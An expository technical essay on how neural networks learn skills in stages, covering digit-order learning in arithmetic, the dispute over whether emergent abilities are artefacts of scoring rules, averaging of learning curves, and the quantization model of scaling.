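Networks sometimes learn parts strictly in turn, with one skill starting to improve rapidly just as another is complete. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the Domino effect in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. The second task appeared a tenth as often as the first but took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long one might expect from its frequency. Its rapid progress began only once the first task was finished.

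They explain the delay with a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to one direction in the space of weights. Some training algorithms move every weight by a fixed amount and use only the sign of the gradient to choose which way to move it. While the frequent skill is still poor, its gradient is much larger than the rare skill's and determines nearly all the signs. The model starts to learn the rare skill when that gradient shrinks towards zero. Plain gradient descent also uses the size of the gradient. With it, the simplified model showed no such switch between skills, and the rare skill's learning time grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. Results with Adam, a very common algorithm, were in between. So the spacing of the stages can depend on the training algorithm as well as on the task.

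A network can also learn skills in sequence because one builds on others. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the input had 32 bits and the network had to learn the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. Progress on the third task sped up right after the first two reached perfect accuracy. This could have been a coincidence, since four-bit parity is harder. The researchers therefore replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but can't be computed from the first two answers. The network learned this task much later, which is good evidence that it had been reusing the two-bit answers in the original experiment.

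If a network learns parts strictly one after another, learning time grows in proportion to the number of parts rather than to the logarithm of that number. Ten parts that take 100 steps each need 1,000 steps. If each part's score starts at zero, the average part score rises steadily throughout, but whole-answer accuracy stays at zero until step 900. Under the formula for independent parts, the average part score would rise fastest at the start. The whole-answer curves could look similar in both cases, but separate curves for each part would easily distinguish them.

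### Addition from the highest digit down

In the parity experiment, the network learned the simpler parts before their combination, as one would expect. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 10.63 million weights on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People start with the units, because carries move from right to left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units.

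The networks normally write the thousands digit first, so they have to anticipate all the carries. To test whether this order explains why they learn that digit first, Zhao and colleagues had networks write the answers backwards, as 0471, which suits the order of the calculation. These networks still learned the highest digit first, and they learned more slowly overall than the networks that wrote normally.

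The order stayed the same with different seeds, with two scrambled writing orders, in networks of 20 million and 100 million weights, and in a pretrained Pythia model with about a billion. However, with two other ways of encoding token positions, the networks learned the top three digits in the same order but had still not learned the units after more than two million steps. In a variant that processes its input differently, the units eventually overtook the tens.

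In other experiments, networks often but not always learned the highest digits first. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to add two numbers and write the result backwards, the digit it got right during the plateau was also the leading one, the final carry. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) likewise reports that models learned the higher digits of a sum first. But in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the network learned the digits semi-independently, and once it had found the units digit, its loss on that digit quickly became the lowest.

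### Multiplication from both ends

For multiplication, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The network learned the digits of the answer from the highest down, except for the units digit, which it learned early and in parallel. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also found that the two end digits were learned fastest in this kind of multiplication. It attributes this to the units digit needing no carry and the top digit being only a carry.

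Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces a similar pattern, but the middle digits are harder to learn. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), networks given the digits spaced apart learned the two outer digits of the eight-digit product first, then the next pair inwards, and the middle pair last. Ignoring carries, each outer digit depends on one pair of input digits, while the middle digits depend on up to four pairs. Without the spacing, the networks never learned the middle digits.

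*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports a network that learned only four of the eight answer digits under standard training. It learned the first two and the last, and eventually one more. A larger model did not learn the remaining four either. If such a network guesses those four digits at random, it gets 55% of all digits right but only 0.01% of whole answers. The exact-match curve would suggest that the network has learned nothing, and the 55% might suggest that it half knows every digit. Only a separate accuracy curve for each digit shows which ones it has learned.

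### Why the highest digit comes first

Zhao and colleagues explain the order through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so it carries some information about the thousands digit of the answer. But a single units digit carries no information about the units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers make all ten results equally likely whatever that digit is. The same holds for the tens and the hundreds.

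This changes once the carry out of a column is known. For example, if the units column carries nothing to the tens, its four digits add up to at most 9, so when one of them is 9, the answer must also end in 9. Zhao and colleagues proved that, given the carry, every input digit has positive mutual information with the answer digit in its own column. They hypothesize that the network first learns the only correlation available from the start, and that this gives it information about carries, which makes the next digit learnable.

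They then computed the same quantities from the network's predictions during training. Each one approached its value in the data at about the time the loss dropped and the corresponding digit improved. This match in timing fits the hypothesis, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not directly identify how the network represents the carry.

A stronger test is to interfere with the training. In one set of runs, researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, making that digit impossible to learn. In the answers written backwards, the other three digits were still correct, but the network learned none of them. Their error rates stayed near 90%, the level of guessing, for hundreds of thousands of steps.

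Random digits also add noise to training, which could have caused the damage. The researchers therefore did another run in which every digit was correct but the loss on the thousands digit was set to zero, so the network received no feedback on it. The three lower digits again stayed near 90% error over 800,000 steps. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each part has an independent chance of being learned.

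The digits do not depend on each other in a strict sequence. When the network wrote the answers backwards and the hundreds were randomised, it had difficulty learning the tens and could not learn the units, but it could still learn the units when the tens were randomised. When it wrote the answers normally, randomising the hundreds only slowed it down. It learned the tens after about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units after about 200,000 instead of 40,000.

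### Parts that get worse

Networks can also temporarily lose a part they have learned. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compare two four-digit numbers and answer "greater", "less" or "equal". In a fifth of the training examples the numbers were identical. To measure each digit place separately, they used pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157.

The network first learned to tell apart pairs that differ in the thousands digit. Around step 200, its errors on these pairs increased. It was starting to learn when to answer "equal", and the three matching digits seem to have made it more likely to give that answer. Later it learned to do both. Runs with two other seeds showed the same kind of dip in accuracy. On test pairs drawn in the same way as the training examples, however, all groups of questions improved together, so an ordinary test set would not have shown this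 interference.

A sorting task produced even larger failures of this kind. The network had to put four numbers in order, some with three digits and some with four. In one test, the only four-digit number began with a low digit and the other three began with high ones, as in 2774, 524, 996 and 875. At step 150, the network started nearly 80% of its answers with the first digit of the four-digit number, as if that number were the smallest. It had begun to compare first digits but did not yet reliably compare lengths first. The error rate rose as these skills developed and fell once the network combined them correctly.

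Zhao and colleagues also argue that the skills compete during training. When all the training numbers had four digits, so that length no longer mattered, the network reached 80% at comparing first digits after 130 steps instead of 310. This is weaker evidence than the dips, because the test used only four-digit numbers and only one example in 16 of the mixed training set consisted entirely of such numbers. Some of the delay may come from having less practice with them.

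### Choosing which parts to measure

A textbook procedure is a hypothesis about how the network divides up the task, and for addition it would have been a poor guide to what the network learns first. Someone who expected the units digit to come first, and measured only that digit, would have seen an error rate near 90% until late in training and concluded that the network was not learning. It is safer to measure all the digits, and to try descriptions of the task that are not taught in school.

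The size of the error is one of these. If the right answer is 2000 and the network writes 1999, all four digits are wrong although the answer is off by only one. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the network's answers from the true sums, the differences formed a bell curve around zero that narrowed throughout training. The network behaved like an approximate calculator that grew more precise, which also explains why it learned the highest digit first.

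Each digit also has its own chance level, 10% for the units but 25% for the thousands, which can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The thousands digit is 1 about 46% of the time, so a network that always writes 1 there would seem far ahead on that digit without using the question.

The order in which parts improve doesn't show that one depends on another, since an easier part will improve first even if the two are unrelated. Liu and colleagues needed their unrelated parity task to rule this out, and Zhao and colleagues needed the runs without feedback on the thousands digit. When retraining is practical, the most direct way to test for dependence is to change one part and see how the others respond.

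## Checking whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Whole-answer accuracy can rise late and steeply even when every digit of the answer improves gradually. A jump in a published curve may therefore come from the scoring rule alone. Most of the debate about this concerns emergent abilities, so researchers have mostly compared finished models of different sizes, but the same checks work on checkpoints from a single training run.

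### The claim in dispute

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from those models. One of their broadest examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects. In three model families, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues did not claim that such thresholds are fixed. Better training data, for example, could lower them.

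Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule and the choice of test data can produce both the sharp rise and the failure to predict it.

### The mirage argument

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's average loss on text falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose the loss per token on a particular task also falls smoothly, for instance as (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of weights, *c* > 0 and *α* < 0. (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use this power law only as an illustration.) The probability of getting a token right is *p* = exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

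Suppose a score counts an answer as correct only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If each token is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the answer is correct with probability *p*^*L*. With *L* = 5, that probability is 3% when *p* is 0.5, 59% when *p* is 0.9 and 95% when *p* is 0.99. The expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), is proportional to the error rate, and for the same values of *p* it is 2.5, 0.5 and 0.05. The table shows these calculations for an invented model family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

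| Weights | Loss per token | Probability of the right token | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.2 |

The last premise is that a test with *n* questions cannot detect a success rate below 1/*n*. The smallest model in the table gives about one right answer in 3,000, so on a 200-question test it would score zero 94% of the time and seem to have no ability. If researchers also have only a few large models, most of the rise may fall between two neighbouring points on the plot.

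The independence assumption is the weakest part of the mathematics, as the digit examples showed, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that it is false. In their appendix, they call one step "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They use the formula only to reproduce the general shape of published curves.

Even assuming independence, I would not call the rise in the table a jump, because exact match needs a thousandfold increase in size to get from 2% to 61%. A rise would look abrupt only if the loss on the task fell faster than it does here, or if the plot contained few models.

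Published scores allow a rough check of how fast the loss falls, because under the formula −ln(accuracy) equals *L* times the loss per token. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes a well-known case, three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The total loss on an answer would then be about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats. For each doubling in size, the loss fell by about 42% between the first two models and about 48% between the last two. This is close to a single power law, so the jump is compatible with smooth improvement, although three points cannot establish it. The improvement is also fast. At this rate a model ten times larger has about a seventh of the loss, compared with half in the table, so the scoring rule is only part of the reason for the steep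 curve.

Multiple-choice tests need a different argument because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model has some continuous underlying score and the test reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold. Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

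The less the jumps vary, the more sharply the chance of clearing the bar rises with the average jump. If jump heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance of clearing a 100 cm bar goes from 10% to 90% as the average jump rises from about 94 to 106 cm. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, the average has to rise from about 74 to 126 cm for the same change. Test questions that differ widely in difficulty will likewise cross their thresholds at very different scales, so average accuracy will rise slowly. A threshold therefore explains a sudden change on one question better than it explains a sudden change in the average over thousands, unless something makes most of the questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale.

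### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first rescored arithmetic answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, both tasks showed a late jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement looked gradual. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

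This is good evidence that the smaller models were not simply incapable. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the two largest models differ 26-fold in size. Berti and colleagues also object that the plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The objection is fair, because the logarithm of *p*^*L* is *L* times the logarithm of *p*, so if the per-token curve is smooth, a logarithmic plot of exact match must be smooth too. Such a plot can show that the rise was partly foreseeable from small models, but on an ordinary scale the rise is as steep as before.

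The second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. To find possible jumps, the researchers divided the total rise in a score across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. In a separate hand-annotated set, only four metrics did, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the abilities claimed to appear suddenly.

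These counts depend on the cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers required a ratio above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of 8.5, which is the 85-point rise divided by the median step of 10 points. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the benchmark's tasks use those two metrics. If most of them do, those metrics will account for most of the jumps whatever the cause.

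Some of the jumps could also be due to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that BIG-Bench offers an enormous number of combinations of task, metric and model family, and a few will look emergent by luck. (They estimate about a million combinations, although the numbers they give multiply to 88,000. That is still plenty.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also replaced the metric on individual tasks for Google's LaMDA models. On tasks with a jump under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared when the models were scored with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

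In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters, yet seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when success required several correct answers in a row. A third type of network gave the same result on handwritten digits.

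These experiments prove that a score can create a jump, but they cannot show that a score created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that large language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Does performance on the task improve smoothly?

The mirage argument depends on smooth improvement on one particular task, but scaling laws describe the average loss over ordinary text, which can fall smoothly even if its parts do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothesis that models learn many separate units of ability and may learn each one all at once. Under this hypothesis, the model learns the units at different times because some are useful far more often than others, so the total loss still falls smoothly.

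*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (Wei, 2023), a reply to the critics, shows that the cross-entropy loss for one task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This seems to directly contradict the argument's premise that cross-entropy is smooth.

Jumps under other partial-credit scores are weaker evidence, because a score can give partial credit and still distort gradual progress. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words in the output with a reference translation. BLEU multiplies the results for the four lengths, so a zero for any one length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give the example of a three-word output that scores 0 despite matching its reference perfectly, because it contains no run of four words.

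Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more extensive test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints from all three on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the results against pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text that the models learned from. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

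For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. The average probability of the right option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already improving before it, but they argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. A model that always puts all its probability on option A of four scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only values below 0.75 as better than guessing, and their models reached such values only beyond the threshold.

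They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. The published Brier scores are so low that they suspect someone divided them by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on tasks with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curve would then mostly show smaller models improving from worse than guessing toward the level of guessing. This remains a hypothesis, but it shows why plots of continuous scores should also include the chance level.

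The results of Du and colleagues are strong evidence against the idea that every jump disappears under a continuous score. However, performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump. They also used continuous scores on only two tests, both multiple-choice, so exact-match scoring may still explain some of the pattern on the word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests have a threshold because they are harder. Performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved from the start, so the format alone is probably not the reason.

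The checkpoints in this study also help connect jumps during training with jumps across model sizes. Points from all three models fell on the same curve, so models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. Longer training and larger models both reduce loss, so a single loss threshold can appear as a late rise in performance when plotted against either training time or model size.

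However, Du and colleagues note that pre-training losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different ways of dividing text into tokens. Berti and colleagues describe two models that had the same average loss after a change in the data but performed very differently on later tasks.

### What partial credit measures

Berti and colleagues separately object that edit distance, which was used to rescore the arithmetic, can reward answers that are numerically far off. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets nearly full credit because only one digit is wrong, although it is off by 7,000. Edit distance can also heavily penalize an answer that is numerically close, as the example of 1999 and 2000 showed.

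| Right answer | Output | Exact match | Wrong digits | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 9723 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 9724 | 2724 | Wrong | 1 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 1999 | Wrong | 4 | 1 |

Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. If a model learns to stop after four digits instead of adding further text, its output needs fewer deletions to match the correct answer. A smooth curve under edit distance therefore shows that the outputs changed gradually before the jump, but not that the model gradually got better at addition. Testing that requires a score that tracks addition, such as the size of the numerical error or the accuracy of each digit.

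Scoring a model by the probability it gives the right answer has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues discuss work by Xia and colleagues, who found that this probability rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the wrong options also became more probable, and the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at the end of training. Much of the early improvement could therefore come from learning what answers look like in general.

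### When only complete success counts

Wei also questions whether a smooth alternative score makes a jump less important. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei considers partial credit for it arbitrary and unhelpful. If exact match measures what people need, a sharp rise in it means the model has become much more useful, however the other scores change.

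Barak makes the related point that a long chain of reasoning often fails if a single step is wrong. With 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on 36% of problems, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds on 98%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use the same formula, *p*^*L*, but here the task itself requires every step to be right, and changing the scoring rule would not make a solution with one fatal error useful.

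The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and know of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds. Both sides could agree on every number in the table of model sizes and still disagree about whether to call the rise a mirage.

Wei's strongest example against a purely arithmetical explanation is that on some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises suddenly. Since *p*^*L* always increases with *p*, exact match cannot turn steady improvement per token into a decline. Something besides the scoring rule must be responsible in these cases.

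### Could the rise have been predicted?

A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if it leads to a correct prediction of the score that matters. In the invented model family, the loss halves twice across the three smallest models, so one could extrapolate to a loss of 0.2 for the next model and predict an exact match of 37%. Someone with only the exact-match results of a 200-question test would have much less information for this forecast. But the forecast works because the loss keeps halving and the formula is exactly right, and neither is guaranteed for a real model.

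Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence of smooth scores predicting exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. He considered it an open question whether they could, and how precisely.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of specific wrong options, which fluctuate. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.04 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, and a larger model raises the right option to 0.08. The larger model answers correctly if that wrong option rises to 0.07, but not if it rises to 0.09. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict accuracy, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) suggest that scaling laws for the wrong options may be possible too.

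Barak adds that people often do not know in advance how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts. Even if they can forecast a larger model's loss precisely, they may not be able to say which new tasks it will solve.

### Three separate claims

The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a curve is steep under a given score. Anyone can check this by rescoring the same outputs, and the arithmetic and image experiments show that the choice of score can greatly change how steep the curve is. Du and colleagues show that some tests still have a turning point under continuous scores.

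Another claim is that nobody could have predicted the rise from earlier results. The proper test is to forecast the result from smaller models or earlier checkpoints and then compare the forecast with what happened. Fitting a smooth curve afterward does not show that the rise was predictable. Nor does steepness show that it was unpredictable, since *p*^*L* is steep but can be predicted exactly if one knows how *p* will change. The kink that Du and colleagues found is not a leap, but it is relevant because extrapolating the flat part of the curve would have missed the later improvement.

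The third claim is that something changed abruptly inside the model. None of the rescoring experiments can settle this, because they use only the model's outputs. A mechanism can grow gradually and affect the answer only later, as in grokking, so a jump in behaviour need not match an abrupt internal change. Direct evidence requires measuring the network's internals. Comparisons between finished models of different sizes are especially limited, because they include no checkpoints from during training.

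### How to rescore a jump

The first step is to save the raw outputs at every checkpoint or model size, along with the probabilities of all the listed options and of each token in the right answer. The prompts and the method of choosing answers must stay the same, because otherwise a difference between two scores could come from different outputs.

The next step is to compute several scores on these outputs. For a numerical answer, useful scores are exact match, the accuracy of each digit, the numerical error and the log-probability of the right answer. For a multiple-choice test, it helps to compare accuracy with the Brier score and with the share of probability the model gives the right option among those listed. Each score needs its own chance level. At least one should measure something the model's users would care about, even if its curve is the least smooth.

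The test also needs enough questions to detect low success rates. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a true rate *q* requires about 3/*q* questions, which is about 100 at 3% and 9,000 at 0.03%. Estimating the rate with a standard error of about a quarter of its value requires about 16 successes, or 16/*q* questions, which is more than 47,000 at 0.03%.

Repeated sampling can help when new questions are scarce. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps generating answers to a question until a set number of them pass. They set this number as low as one or two. Hard questions get more attempts, so the test can detect very small success rates. The average number of attempts is the required number of passes divided by the success rate, so a question with a success rate of 1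 in 100,000 needs about 100,000 attempts for one pass.

Dividing passes by attempts overestimates the pass rate on average when sampling stops after a small, fixed number of passes. If the true rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first pass, the average estimate is 4.7%. If sampling stops at the *r*th pass, after *K* attempts, using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) avoids this bias, provided that *r* is at least 2. The method is also poorly suited to multiple-choice tests, as Hu and colleagues note, because a model that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time.

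Once the rates are measurable, researchers can plot exact match on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale and compare it with the value that the per-token probabilities predict. If the two agree and the per-token curve is smooth, the scoring rule is enough to explain the steep rise. If exact match rises much faster than predicted, errors may be clustering in the same answers, or the model may have learned to combine parts it already had. If a turning point remains in the right option's share of the probability, something other than thresholding must explain it.

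*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples and looking for internal measures that change before the jump, all before claiming emergence. Repeating the training with other seeds helps too, where possible, because differences between runs can look like differences between model sizes. The report on the result should state each conclusion with the scores that support it. For example, "exact match rises steeply, while digit accuracy improves gradually" is more useful than "the ability emerges" or "the jump is an artefact".

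### How recent reviews judge the question

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly reject the claims that the scoring rule creates all of the jumps or none of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is disputed whether abilities emerge suddenly, and repeats the argument that smooth underlying scores can produce sharp jumps in accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single runs.

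Berti and colleagues are more critical of the mirage argument. Besides the results of Du and colleagues, they cite experiments in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. The learning changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies, even when the researchers measured it by validation loss. But Berti and colleagues also report an analysis of several thousand models on public leaderboards that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That analysis combined models with different designs and training, which could smooth out jumps within a single model family.

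In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the debate over metrics and loss thresholds misses the main question about emergence, which is how simple components acting together produce abilities of the whole system. Berti and colleagues also look beyond scores. They consider an ability most convincingly emergent when a simplified internal mechanism explains it and changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. They say that most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have never been tested this way.

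## Checking whether averaging hides or blurs the steps

The shape of a curve also depends on what goes into the average. If a network learns 100 questions, mastering a new one in a single jump every 100 steps, its accuracy climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 to 100% over 10,000 steps. Suppose a second network's probability of answering correctly rises steadily from 0 to 1 on all 100 questions at once, over the same 10,000 steps. If it samples its answers, its expected accuracy follows the same line.

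A smooth average therefore doesn't show whether learning was gradual or happened in hidden steps. You can only tell the two networks apart by looking at individual questions. At step 5,000, the first network has a probability of 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, while the second has 0.5 on all of them.

Averaging runs that jump at different times makes the jump look more gradual. If every run follows the same curve, shifted in time, the squared width of the average rise equals the squared width of a single rise plus the variance of the jump times, with widths measured as standard deviations. Suppose the jump times have a standard deviation of 1,000 training steps. If each single rise is 10 steps wide, the average rise is about 1,000 steps wide, and if each is 300 steps wide, the average is about 1,044, so it is almost impossible to tell from the average curve how abrupt the individual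 runs were.

### The same problem in animal learning

Psychologists recognised the problem with averaging long before anyone trained large networks. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces warnings about group-averaged learning curves back to Krechevsky in the 1930s and Estes in the 1950s. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) surveyed records of individual animals and found that conditioned responses often appeared much more abruptly than in the group curves. They argued that the gradual curve was an artefact of averaging.

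But individual curves can also be gradual. In *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Harris (2011) trained rats to expect food after a sound or a light, and fitted each rat's record with a function that can describe either a step or a slow rise. Responding took an average of 129 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a range from 7 to 357. The smooth group average hid this variation.

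Moore and Kuchibhotla add that averaging within one animal's training session hides jumps that happen during the session. Smoothing a network's training curve also hides jumps. A moving average over 1,000 steps turns an instantaneous jump into a ramp 1,000 steps long. Widely spaced checkpoints make a gradual rise look like a jump when the whole rise happens between two of them.

### The quantization model

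*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also describes mathematically how a smooth scaling law can consist of many sudden gains. It proposes that prediction depends on discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The paper assumes that the *k*th quantum is needed on a share *p*ₖ of examples, with *p*ₖ proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1) for some *α* > 0.

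Suppose each example needs only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on its examples from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* > *n*) ≈ *a* + constant × *n*^−*α*.

Each new quantum reduces the loss by a small and steadily shrinking amount, so the total loss falls as a smooth power law.

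Two more assumptions relate *n* to model size and training steps, the quantities that people usually plot. If every quantum uses the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to model size *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^−*α*. If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, *n* grows as *S*^(1/(*α*+1)) over *S* training steps, and the excess loss falls as *S*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)). With *α* = 0.4, halving the excess loss takes about 5.7 times as many weights or 11 times as many steps.

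Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed such a power law. Each input specified a task and contained 100 random bits, and the answer was the parity of three bits specific to that task. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss followed a power law. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers built both the separate tasks and their frequencies into the data.

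The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting embeddings), the loss on some tokens fell at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens with a single drop depend on one quantum and the rest depend on many, which lets the hypothesis fit almost any curve. They admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that the sharp drops could be noise, because they did not have several seeds at each size.

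They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same internal mechanism for tokens with similar gradients. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the scaling law predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the prediction, but it is also consistent with a fairly wide range of other values.

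### Later work on the quantization model

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how much averaging blurs the steps. With 64 parity tasks of differing frequency, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop on a single task. More frequent tasks also tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

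In another experiment, each task combined two parities, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can reach a loss of 0.81 bits by learning that the answer is 1 three times out of four. One parity determines the answer half the time and leaves even odds otherwise, so a network that has learned only one can reach 0.5 bits. Minniti and colleagues show a task whose loss paused near 0.5 bits when the network had learned one parity and dropped sharply when it learned the other. The loss on a token that depends on several quanta might fall in similar steps, but for ordinary text nobody has the list of parts needed to calculate where it should pause.

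*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* for treating quanta as independent and for discovering groups that often do not correspond to interpretable skills. Minniti and colleagues let the difficulty of one quantum depend on which others the network has already learned. In a two-level version of their task, the order of learning depended on how common the questions about each level were. Networks learned the simpler "parent" tasks first when questions about the two levels were about equally common, but learned most of the "child" tasks first when questions about those were five times as common.

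Liu and colleagues find that the model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Under their Domino effect, the *n*th skill is learned after a time proportional to *n* instead of 1/*p*ₙ, which makes the two exponents equal. They consider this closer to published scaling laws but don't claim that it fully describes them.

Other researchers have used the quantization model as a premise. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain how all-or-nothing differences in what an architecture can compute might produce smooth gains in training efficiency. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for repeated training on limited text, assuming that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills. Neither use is direct evidence that language models learn in discrete steps.

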